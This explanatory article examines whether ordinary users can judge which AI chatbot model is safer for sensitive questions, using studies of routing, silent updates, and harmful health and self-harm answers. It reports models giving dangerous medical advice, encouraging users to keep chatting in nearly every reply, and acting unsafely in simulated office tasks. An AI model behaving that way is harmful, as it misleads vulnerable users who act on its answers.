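# Can ordinary users tell which AI model is safe for a sensitive task?

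## What a user would need to know to choose a safe model

People ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about symptoms, debts, legal trouble and suicidal thoughts. Each chatbot runs on one or more *models*, the trained systems that write the answers. Some models give harmful answers more often than others, with differences between companies and between successive releases from the same company. "Safe" here means safe for the person who asks and then acts on the answer. Few studies have directly examined whether that person can tell a safer model from a riskier one.

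Suppose someone who takes daily blood-pressure medication wants to know whether they can also take ibuprofen for back pain, and they have three chatbot apps on their phone. To identify the safest one, they would need to know which model will answer in each app, how often that model gives dangerous answers about combining medicines, and whether that rate still holds after any recent changes by the company. The apps sometimes show a model's name, but not its failure rate on drug questions.

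### From the brand to the answer

Several layers lie between the logo and the words on the screen, and a company can change most of them without changing the name.

| Layer | What it is |
|---|---|
| Product | The named service a person opens, such as ChatGPT |
| Tier | The free or paid plan, which sets the models on offer and the limits on their use |
| Routing | Automatic selection of the model that answers a given message |
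| Version | One release of a model, such as GPT-4o or GPT-5 |
| Snapshot | One fixed, dated copy of a version |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the company places ahead of the user's message |
| Safety filter | A separate program that screens messages or answers and can block them |

ChatGPT in 2026 is a fair illustration. In August its maker, OpenAI, made GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family, the default for free accounts and for the low-cost Go plan, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*. Subscribers to dearer plans could use a model called Sol. So two people could type the same ibuprofen question into the same app on the same evening and get answers from different models. The difference was probably modest. On medical, legal and financial prompts, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat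 limits for free users* (2026) relates, OpenAI measured 62% fewer answers with a factual error from Luna than from the outgoing default, and 68% fewer from Sol. That leaves Luna making such errors about a fifth more often than Sol. (A factual error need not be a dangerous one, and this was the company's own test.)

Heavy use can also move a person to another model. Earlier in the year, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages every three hours, after which chats switched to a "mini" version, a smaller and cheaper model, until the limit reset. The fallback model that OpenAI released in April did not appear in the model picker, the menu where paying users choose a model, according to the notice reproduced in Devicebase's *GPT-5.3 Instant mini in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI has since loosened the limits but still warns that a chat that reaches the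 limit on the slower "Thinking" mode may continue with a different model. The newest model in the news is also not always the one in the chat window. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* lists GPT-6.2 for the company's Work and Codex tools, while regular Chat keeps its existing choices. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that users largely ignored the model switcher, so many people would miss these differences.

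Programmers using a model through the API, the interface for software, can sometimes pin a snapshot, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat* describes as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent. People using the app have no equivalent option. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies and found that none of the seven with both a consumer chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using. A label such as "GPT-5" did not count, because many snapshots can share it. Rewriting the system prompt or retuning a filter can also change the answer without changing the model. Companies announce some changes. For example, OpenAI's *Model release notes* record an update to GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026, under the same name. Others are silent updates, meaning changes that materially affect how the system behaves towards users and that the company does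 not disclose.

### Safe at what, and for whom

Besides the model's name, a user needs a safety score for the specific task and language, because a model's safety can vary with both. In the data-recovery tests in *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026), Meta's LLaMA 4 was relatively safe, mostly because it was cautious, but it got a lot wrong. DeepSeek 3.2 had the second-best safety score in English, 0.866, but scored 0.730 in Bangla. Losing files is much less serious than a dangerous drug interaction, but *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which tested how models answer children, reports a similar pattern on graver subjects. Weaker models scored much lower in Urdu than in English on self-harm, sexual content and family questions. A parent who tested such a chatbot in English would have learned little about how it would answer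 a child in Urdu.

Whether an answer is safe depends on who is asking as well as on the task. Ibuprofen advice that suits a healthy thirty-year-old can be bad advice for someone with failing kidneys. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put health and money questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had another AI model, OpenAI's o3, score the answers on a seven-point scale, once without knowing who was asking and once with a profile of the asker. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote the profiles. Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5 ("safe"). When the profile described a highly vulnerable person, such as someone with a low income, few friends and a chronic illness, the same answers scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For people at low risk, they scored 5 or 6.

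Including up to five facts about the person in the prompt helped a little. The score for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still a point below the score that o3 gave without a profile. Nobody checked o3's scores against human experts, so the exact differences deserve little weight. The direction was the same for all three models, though, which is a problem for anyone who chooses by published scores, because a score for an average user overstates safety most for the most vulnerable users.

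### Three meanings of "can tell"

A claim that users can or cannot tell which AI is safe may refer to any of three abilities, and a person may have one without the others.

One thing a user needs is the ability to recognise an unsafe answer. To measure it, a researcher shows people answers that experts have already scored, then counts how often they flag the unsafe ones and how often they flag safe ones by mistake. Raw accuracy is a misleading measure because, if one answer in ten is unsafe, a person who approves everything is right 90% of the time without catching any unsafe answers. Someone who is guessing flags safe and unsafe answers at the same rate or, when choosing between one safe and one unsafe answer, picks correctly half the time. Success means flagging unsafe answers far more often than safe ones, and on a drug question people should catch nearly all the unsafe ones. The cues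 people rely on may not help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which adding an explanation made people rely more on an answer whether it was right or wrong, while adding sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers.

Users need no medical judgement to notice that a model has changed, since its tone may be enough. To test fairly whether they notice, researchers can switch the model for some people but not others, then ask everyone whether anything changed. If people can tell, reports of a change will come mainly from the group whose model was switched, whereas if they are guessing, both groups will report changes equally often. In a test where people must pick the odd one out of three answers, guessing would be right a third of the time. Even when people do notice a change, it may have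 nothing to do with safety, because companies tune the qualities that users notice. OpenAI described its GPT-5.3 Instant update as work on tone, relevance and conversational flow. A user could notice the new manner and wrongly infer that the model is safer, or miss a real change in safety because the manner stayed the same.

Users also have beliefs about which model is safer, and a researcher can only mark these right or wrong against measured results for the task at hand. A random guess picks the safer of two models half the time. With three models, it picks the safest one time in three and gets the whole order right one time in six. Users succeed if they beat those odds and keep beating them when the ranking changes, since a person who always names the most famous company will look well informed whenever that company leads. A person can hold correct beliefs without any skill at judging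 answers, for example by having read the results of a good test.

### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists call a purchase of this kind a *credence good*, meaning one whose quality buyers cannot readily judge even after use. Darby and Karni (1973) added the category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* to two existing ones, "search" goods, which buyers can inspect before paying, and "experience" goods, which they can judge once they have used them. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes and wine as examples of these two. The standard example of a credence good is car repair. The customer can tell afterwards whether the car runs but not whether it needed all that work, and the person who diagnoses the fault also sells the repair, as Chiu and Karni (2020) stress in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*.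 Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish undertreatment, where the customer gets less than the problem requires, from overtreatment, where the customer gets more. They cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

A medication answer fits the description quite well. If the chatbot approves the ibuprofen and the person takes it for a week and feels fine, they still can't tell whether the advice was sound or was the kind that injures one person in fifty. False reassurance corresponds to undertreatment, and needless alarm to overtreatment. The seller's motive is different, though, because a mechanic earns more from a bigger repair, while a chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee, or nothing, makes no money by recommending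 another blood test. Second opinions are also nearly free. Customers in Chiu and Karni's model pay for each further diagnosis, but the person with the bad back can paste the question into the other two apps within a minute. Even if all three models agree, they may share a mistake.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows that hidden quality can stop all trade in a market. Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, but buyers cannot tell the cars apart. At a price p, only owners whose car is worth p or less will sell, so the average car on offer has quality p/2. That car is worth only 0.75p to a buyer. This shortfall exists at any price, so nobody trades, even though every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner. In milder cases, the bad cars, or "lemons", drive many of the good ones out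 of the market.

Similarly, a company that spends heavily on safer drug advice may gain few customers from it if they cannot see the difference. Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, licensing and brand names, and he observed that sellers often attach an old brand name to a new product. A brand protects buyers partly because disappointed customers can go elsewhere. This protection is weak when customers never find out that the advice was bad, or when one name covers several successive models.

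The clearest flaw in the comparison with used cars is that outsiders can test chatbots. A university can send a model thousands of drug questions, have pharmacists score the replies and publish the result, but nobody could do the same for every used car on the market. Users would then only need to hear about the result. Abraham and Bucknall found two obstacles to such testing. Six of the nine companies they studied have terms of service that restrict outside benchmarking or may discourage it, and no outsider could confirm that the model in a published safety evaluation was the one answering customers.

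### How many bad answers it takes

Could a person do without published tests and learn from use? Suppose model A answers a certain kind of question unsafely 10% of the time and model B 20%, and suppose, generously, that the user recognises every unsafe answer on sight. After ten questions to each, B will look at least as good as A about 38% of the time, through luck alone. A dependable verdict takes many more. Let a and b be the two rates. If the user accepts a 5% risk of seeing a gap between equally safe models, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, the number of questions to each model is roughly

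n ≈ 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)²

which comes to about 200.

A less accurate user might flag 60% of unsafe answers and also 40% of safe ones. This user would flag 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.40, or 42%, of model A's answers and 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.40, or 44%, of model B's. The gap between the models shrinks from ten points to two. Because the number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, the smaller gap multiplies it by 25, and the noise from false alarms nearly doubles it again. The user now needs to ask each model about 9,600 questions. At one question a day in total, a perfect judge would finish in thirteen months and this user in a little over fifty years. Engadget reports that GPT-5.5 Instant was the free default in ChatGPT from May to August, a much shorter time than either would need.

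The rates are invented, and they support only the narrow conclusion that personal experience is a weak guide to rare failures. If one model failed on half its answers and another on 5%, someone who judged every answer correctly would need to ask each model only about fifteen questions to tell which was safer.

Real people may not manage even that. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 people thirty decisions each, about skin-cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. Participants could decide alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they learned at once whether the decision was correct. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, or "lemons", about 15%. Participants who saw only the systems' names delegated too rarely when lemons were scarce and too often when lemons were common, and they improved only slightly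 with practice. The researchers replaced the systems after every decision, so nobody could get to know one as a regular user of an app might. But the gap between good and bad systems was far wider than in the example above, and participants got immediate feedback, which the person with the ibuprofen question may never get.

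## How much models and versions differ in safety

Published tests can help people who can't learn from experience which chatbot is safer, but only if the models differ in safety and different tests give consistent results about which is safer. Researchers have found wide gaps between the best and worst models on the market. The results are much less consistent for comparisons between the leading companies' models, or between one version of ChatGPT's model and the next.

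### The same prompts for every model

The simplest way to compare models is to send them all the same prompts and count the unsafe replies. Contreras (2026), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, did this with models from ten companies. An AI system wrote 25 provocative prompts for each of ten subjects, including self-harm, hate speech and professional advice, and then marked each reply safe or unsafe against a written policy. Contreras threw out 24 prompts that the system had marked inconsistently. A human rater checked one reply in twenty and agreed with the system 93% of the time. (Contreras works for Aymara, the company that makes the system.)

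The average share of safe replies ranged from 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R. No model was best in all ten subjects. Command R still replied safely to 90.9% of the misinformation prompts. The highest score on privacy and impersonation was only 45.5%, from Haiku.

Contreras compared the models two at a time and found no gap larger than chance could plausibly produce, not even the 34 points between first and last. But that comparison treated the ten subjects as unrelated measurements, so the large differences between easy subjects (misinformation averaged 95.7%) and hard ones (privacy averaged 24.3%) counted as noise. Every model faced the same ten subjects, so a fairer test subtracts those differences. Recalculating this way from the published statistics removes about three-quarters of the noise and lowers the smallest gap that chance would not plausibly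 produce from about 41 points to about 21. Haiku then scores clearly higher than Command R, but still not clearly higher than GPT-4.1 (85.5%) or even Gemini 2.5 Pro (75.5%), so a user choosing among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have learned very little from the ranking.

Scores varied widely in the categories closest to sensitive tasks, from 50% to 100% safe on self-harm and from 20% to 90% on medical, psychological, legal and financial advice. But the advice score rests on only 20 prompts, and the policy behind it dealt largely with disclaimers. It barred models from giving such advice without clearly stating that the reply was not professional advice, and from making specific, high-stakes recommendations as if they were licensed experts. A sound answer with no disclaimer could therefore fail. Contreras also excluded a prompt from someone who had found a lump and wanted to know whether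 to worry, which is much closer to what people really ask than most of the prompts that were kept.

Contreras ran these tests in May and June 2025, so the models are now more than a year old. Researchers have since found large gaps among newer models, though their tests covered harm to other people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested whether ten chatbots would help teenage users plan violent attacks. According to The Star's *AI chatbots offer children harm as if it were help, says activist* (2026), only Claude and Snapchat's My AI consistently refused. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by Kowal, Timm and colleagues, found that newer GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme causes such as radicalisation, whereas Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any such request. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong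 and colleagues, 2026) put 12 models in charge of simulated office tasks. The models acted unsafely in 47.1% of trials on average, and several did so in more than 70%.

A model's refusal to help plan an attack is weak evidence about the safety of its drug advice. The work by Kowal and colleagues does show, however, that what users know about a model's safety can be out of date by the next release. GPT and Claude had improved since the previous round of the same test, and Gemini had got worse.

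### GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the October update

A newer version of a company's model can give more harmful answers than the one it replaced. In a test published in October 2025, CCDH sent GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5, the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug use. GPT-4o gave 52 harmful answers and GPT-5 gave 63, according to Quinn in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. When the researchers asked for a list of common self-harm methods, GPT-5 supplied six, while GPT-4o told the user to get help, according to Landymore in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*.

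The gap between 52 and 63 looks less decisive after a little arithmetic. The harmful shares are 43.3% and 52.5%, which is 9.2 points apart. Suppose both models really had the same rate, 115 out of 240, or 47.9%. From one test to the next, the gap between them would then vary by luck with a standard error of

√(0.479 × 0.521 × 2/120) ≈ 0.064

or 6.4 points. The observed gap is 1.42 times that. Two equally safe models would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 16% of the time. In the usual notation, p ≈ 0.16, and researchers conventionally want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference real.

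This calculation treats the 240 answers as independent, but both models answered the same prompts, so the answers come in pairs. A paired comparison, which counts only the prompts on which exactly one model gave a harmful answer, can be more sensitive. The totals imply that there were 11 more prompts on which only GPT-5 gave a harmful answer than prompts on which only GPT-4o did, but they don't give either count. If the counts were 18 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4o, the gap would be hard to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.04). If they were 31 and 20, the paired comparison would be no more convincing than the unpaired one (p ≈ 0.16). A reader would need the results for each prompt to settle this.

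Collecting several answers to each prompt would also help, because a model can refuse a request once and grant it the next time. In the comparison of versions, each model answered each prompt only once. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* explains that, for an earlier investigation of ChatGPT, CCDH sent each of 60 prompts through the API 20 times.

CCDH also measured how often each version encouraged the user to continue the conversation. Quinn reports that GPT-5 did so in 99% of its replies and GPT-4o in 9%, a difference large enough to be clear without a significance test. Whether this encouragement is dangerous depends on what the model offers, since "would you like help finding a counsellor?" also keeps the conversation going.

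OpenAI replied that CCDH had used the API, without the extra protections in the chat window, and had tested GPT-5 before an update in early October. About two weeks later, OpenAI published its own figures for that update in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut the replies that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. The August and October versions were both "GPT-5 Instant", the default model in ChatGPT. On a set of conversations in which users showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% for the August version to 92.6% for the October one. On unhealthy emotional dependence, it rose from 50.7% to 97.6%.

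These gains are very large, but the way OpenAI built the tests inflates them somewhat. It chose cases for the two sets that its existing models handled badly, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A new model that was no safer overall, but failed on different questions, would score much better on the same sets. Two older self-harm tests, which OpenAI had not created for this update, are probably a better guide. The share of unacceptable responses fell from 12.6% to 6.7% when users expressed an intention to harm themselves, and from 19.5% to 11.0% when they asked for instructions. Both rates fell by almost half in seven weeks, while the model's name stayed the same. An AI grader did the scoring. The new snapshot was also slightly less accurate on short factual questions (44% correct, down from 46%).

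OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025) records news reports from the end of November that UK psychologists posing as patients in crisis had found ChatGPT-5 reinforcing delusions and missing warning signs. These failures don't rule out a large improvement, since even a 90% cut in bad replies would leave plenty for a determined tester to find.

### Better at noticing a crisis, worse at holding back

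Asking for a single verdict of "safer" or "less safe" may also be a mistake. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, measured parts of safety separately after users attached to GPT-4o complained that its successors lacked its warmth. A clinical psychologist scripted 14 conversations of ten messages each, on subjects from burnout to suicidal thoughts. The researchers ran every script five times with each of three models: GPT-4o, the intermediate model o4-mini, and GPT-5-mini, the smallest GPT-5 model they could then find in free ChatGPT accounts. An AI judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities, four of which appear here with the weighted overall score.

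| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 |
| Weighted overall score | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

Empathy hardly changed. Crisis detection improved with each model, but advice safety (avoiding harmful advice and advice that should come from a professional) and reliability (factual accuracy and suitable referrals) got worse.

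Averages over ten messages understate how much the difference between models could matter to one person. In a script about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection dropped to 3.6 at the second and third messages, just as the teenager was opening up. The newer GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8, so it was the better choice for someone hiding a crisis. But in a script about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored higher on advice safety (9.68 versus 7.64) and may have been better for someone asking whether to change their treatment.

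The overall scores don't show this. They are so close that luck could easily explain the difference, and they depend on how each category is weighted. Keeman and Keeman gave crisis detection 30% of the total and advice safety 20%, because they considered missing a crisis the worst mistake. If those two weights were swapped, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini would both score 9.20, and GPT-4o would lead if advice safety counted for even more.

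These numbers are tentative. No clinician scored the replies independently, and Michael Keeman founded the company that makes the scoring tool. The statistical tests counted five runs of the same script as if they were five different situations, so they overstate how certain the results are. GPT-5-mini is also newer and smaller than GPT-4o, and this comparison cannot show which difference caused the changes.

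### Why the tests disagree

CCDH found GPT-5 worse than GPT-4o, OpenAI found a later GPT-5 much better than an earlier one, and Keeman and Keeman found mixed results. All three could be right, because they compared different pairs of models, asked different questions, and used different definitions of a bad answer.

If someone asks a chatbot how to get through a five-day fast, the model might explain how, list the symptoms that mean the person should stop, and give an eating-disorder helpline number. CCDH's researchers would probably count this reply as harmful, because they regarded warnings placed beside dangerous content as a token gesture. A scorer who gives credit for safeguards might pass it. Most tests built on dangerous requests would rate a refusal as safe, even though it would not tell a person who was going to fast anyway about the warning signs.

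OpenAI changed its training between these models, which made the scoring rule matter more. It had trained earlier models mainly to refuse dangerous requests. For GPT-5 it introduced "safe completions", which aim to give as much help as safety limits allow. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about the energy needed to light a firework, which could come from a hobbyist or a bomb-maker. A model trained this way will tend to lose marks on a test that rewards refusal, but may not on one that judges the harm in the finished answer. CCDH maintained that the new method prevented unsafe output less well than refusals had, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). OpenAI held that the method improved both safety and helpfulness.

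The prompts matter just as much. A request for self-harm methods is openly dangerous, so the model only has to recognise it. When someone mentions chest pain on the stairs and asks for stretches, the request itself isn't dangerous, and the model has to spot a possible heart problem that the person has missed. A company could train a model to refuse every openly dangerous request without making it any better at spotting heart problems.

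### Three years of real health questions

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examines how often people get bad answers to their own questions. It uses the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who were paid to donate them. The histories contain 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, including 15,555 about health from 754 of the donors.

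An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, read each reply along with the preceding exchanges. It rated how likely the reply was to cause harm, how severe that harm could be, and how good the safeguards were, then gave an overall score on Kempermann and colleagues' scale from 1 ("highly dangerous") to 7 ("exceptionally safe"). The researchers scored each conversation by its lowest-scoring reply and called it high-risk if that score was 3 or lower.

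Most conversations scored well, with a median of 6, but between 20.6% and 26.3% were high-risk, depending on the country. More than half of the users in every country had at least one high-risk conversation. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations to find the faults. In 61, ChatGPT had given incorrect or harmful advice, and in 56 it had failed to send the person to a professional or had played down the urgency (some conversations had several faults). ChatGPT gave one user who described chest pain on exertion a list of harmless causes, and it gave another user with severe anaemia suggestions about diet and exercise.

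The data also recorded which model answered each conversation, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could compare versions across the 14,420 health conversations in which a single model gave all the replies. The high-risk share rose with each version in all four countries, from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Most of the increase came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, with little change between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

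| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

GPT-5.2, the newest version in the data, did not follow the pattern. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe a fall only in India and Nigeria, but its rates in Brazil and Pakistan are also lower than GPT-5.1's. Because the data include as few as 30 GPT-5.2 conversations in one country, a figure for this version can easily be wrong by ten points or more. The donations stopped months before GPT-5.6 Luna became the free default, so we cannot tell from them whether the improvement lasted.

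The long rise may reflect changes in who was asking and what they asked over three years, rather than OpenAI's models getting more dangerous. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found the same order of versions after they allowed for the country and the type of question. Among the 240 people who had taken health questions to both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the judge flagged 19.0% of the GPT-5 conversations and 27.8% of the GPT-5.1 conversations. This comparison avoids the problem of different people using the two versions, but it doesn't account for changes over time, since the same person may have turned to GPT-5.1 later with a worse illness or more confidence in the product.

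The scoring rule could also have produced part of the increase. Each conversation takes the score of its worst reply, so a longer conversation has more chances to fail. If 3% of replies were high-risk and each reply was independent of the others, a conversation with five replies would have a 14% chance of being flagged and one with ten replies a 26% chance, even with the same model. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may keep people talking for longer, and also that they refuse less and answer more. If both are true, some of the rise would reflect a real change in behaviour and some the greater number of replies.

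Another weakness is that no clinician checked the judge's scores. The researcher who read the 128 flagged conversations found a concrete fault in every one, which suggests that the judge did not flag them at random, but the researcher knew which conversations it had flagged. The donors were crowdworkers willing to share their chats for money, and in India and Pakistan most were men and more than half were 25 or younger, so their rates do not describe whole countries, let alone users in Europe or North America. The "GPT-5" figures presumably also mix conversations from before and after the October update, which OpenAI had reported as a large improvement.

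Roy Chowdhury and Garimella claim only that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT. The evidence supports this claim, which is enough to undermine the common assumption that the latest version must be the safest. The type of question predicted risk better than the version did. Questions about a person's own symptoms led to high-risk conversations 33–40% of the time, compared with 8–12% for requests for general health information.

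A user could hardly have noticed the change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 by counting bad experiences. Someone who judged every conversation perfectly would need about 360 health conversations with each version to detect a rise from 19.0% to 27.8%, by the formula used earlier for two invented models. The median donor with any health conversations had five in total.

### The smaller models

ChatGPT has often moved people to a mini variant of the main model after they reached a usage limit. In the donated histories, GPT-5-mini had the highest high-risk share of any model in all four countries, at 30.1–40.6%, compared with 19.0–24.3% for GPT-5. If the model caused that gap, reaching the limit reduced safety more than most version changes did.

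The change of model may not have caused the flagged replies, or may not have been the only cause. Someone who reaches a limit has been using ChatGPT heavily that day, perhaps because something is badly wrong, and longer conversations are more likely to contain a flagged reply. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did not compare the two models' replies to the same question.

Contreras did send identical prompts to large and small models, and the small ones scored about as well as the large ones. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 86.2% and the larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored 86.0%. GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest of OpenAI's three, was within 0.2 points of the full GPT-4.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, these were earlier models, and the prompts were designed to provoke. Refusing an obviously bad request may take less ability than recognising that an ordinary-sounding symptom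 is urgent. If so, small models would do well on the first kind of test and poorly on the second, but nobody in these studies ran both tests on the same pair of models.

### Average safety and a particular person

Even a perfectly measured safety ranking describes an average over many people and questions. Suppose model A gives unsafe advice to 10% of people with healthy kidneys and 40% of people with kidney disease, while model B gives it to 20% of both groups. If one person in ten has kidney disease, A's overall rate is 13% and B's is 20%. A would rank as safer, but a kidney patient who chose it over B would be twice as likely to get unsafe advice.

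An average can leave out how risky a reply is for a particular user. In 5,657 of the health conversations in the donated histories, the user had revealed something relevant in an earlier chat, such as a chronic illness, a medicine or a period of severe distress. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had an AI model collect these facts into a profile, then asked the judge to score the same replies again for that person. The high-risk share rose from 29.3% to 44.9%. Of the conversations that had looked acceptable without the profile, 25.8% became high-risk with it, and far fewer moved the other way.

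A user in India asked ChatGPT for exercises to tone their muscles, and it recommended heavy compound lifts. The judge first gave this advice a safety score of 6, since the main danger was poor form. The user's profile then showed past surgery on the small intestine. Heavy lifting therefore risked a hernia or an internal tear, and the score fell to 1. Fitness advice went from one of the safest-looking categories to one of the riskiest, with 55–68% of conversations flagged when the judge had the users' profiles.

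Some of this increase may come from the instructions. The second time, the judge had to work through the person's vulnerabilities before scoring anything, which could have led it to find more risk. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked the separate ratings for likelihood, severity and safeguards, whose definitions had stayed the same. All three moved towards greater risk, so the increase is unlikely to be just a quirk of the final score. However, the judge had also seen the list of vulnerabilities before giving those ratings, so the instructions could have affected them too.

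Neither this study nor the experiment by Kempermann and colleagues established that the ranking of two models reverses for particular people, as it does for A and B in the kidney example. Kempermann and colleagues found that scores for highly vulnerable people fell by a similar amount with all three models, so switching between them would not have solved the problem. For people of medium vulnerability, scores for health advice fell by about a point, while scores for financial advice held steady.

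Telling the chatbot more about oneself had helped only a little, and this was not mainly because people misjudged which facts to mention. Kempermann and colleagues asked regular chatbot users which facts about themselves they would be most likely to include in a question, and asked professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice. On health topics, the two top-five lists shared 4.5 items on average. However, what users say they would include may differ from what they type.

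## Experiments on whether people recognise unsafe answers

Gaps in the published averages would matter less if people could spot bad answers themselves. A kidney patient who recognised dangerous advice could ignore it, whichever model gave it. Researchers have tested whether people without special training can recognise such advice.

### Medical answers that doctors had graded

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer 150 questions that registered physicians had already answered for the public on the website HealthTap. Four physicians marked each AI answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" for accuracy. An answer counted as high-accuracy if nobody marked it "no" and at most two marked it "maybe", and as low-accuracy if most of the marks were "maybe" or worse. By this rule, 56% of the answers were high-accuracy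 and 44% low-accuracy.

One person had air trapped under the skin (subcutaneous emphysema) and asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix it. The HealthTap doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Someone who has never heard of the condition would see nothing odd in that answer.

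Shekar and colleagues picked 30 answers from doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers, and ran three experiments with about 100 people in each. Every participant read ten questions with one answer to each. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written the answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones, about what they would get by chance. Their confidence averaged nearly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

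But a person who can't tell who wrote an answer might still see that it is bad. In the second experiment, participants judged the answers without knowing the source.

| Judgement | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfying (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

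People responded a little to quality, rating the high-accuracy AI answers better than the low-accuracy ones on every measure. They rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. But the trust scores overlap so much that if someone rated one answer of each kind, the high-accuracy answer would score higher only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For validity, trust and completeness, Shekar and colleagues report statistically significant gaps only between the high-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' answers. They found no significant difference in willingness to follow the advice.

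The finding that attracts most attention is that participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. However, the doctors' writing may have lowered their ratings. Some had apparently typed in a hurry, with misspellings and half-finished sentences, and participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand (3.97 out of 5, against about 4.5 for the AI).

The grades are also questionable, because the physicians who set them knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians marked the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing which was which, they found no significant difference in accuracy, whereas physicians who knew the source marked the AI answers much lower. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been as good as the doctors', in which case laypeople who rated the two alike were right. An answer could also fall into the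 low-accuracy group without any physician calling it wrong, if three of the four chose "maybe". The experiment is decent evidence that people are poor at detecting doubtful medical answers, but much weaker evidence that they are poor at detecting clearly dangerous ones.

GPT-3 is also a very old model now, and its answers averaged just over 40 words, far shorter than a typical chatbot reply today. Newer chatbots still make mistakes. In February 2025, experts audited five of them with questions on subjects prone to misinformation and found problems in 49.6% of the answers, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). It is unclear whether laypeople would find a newer model's errors easier or harder to spot, but they might well be harder if they are rarer and just as fluent as the text around them.

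### Looking for faults on purpose

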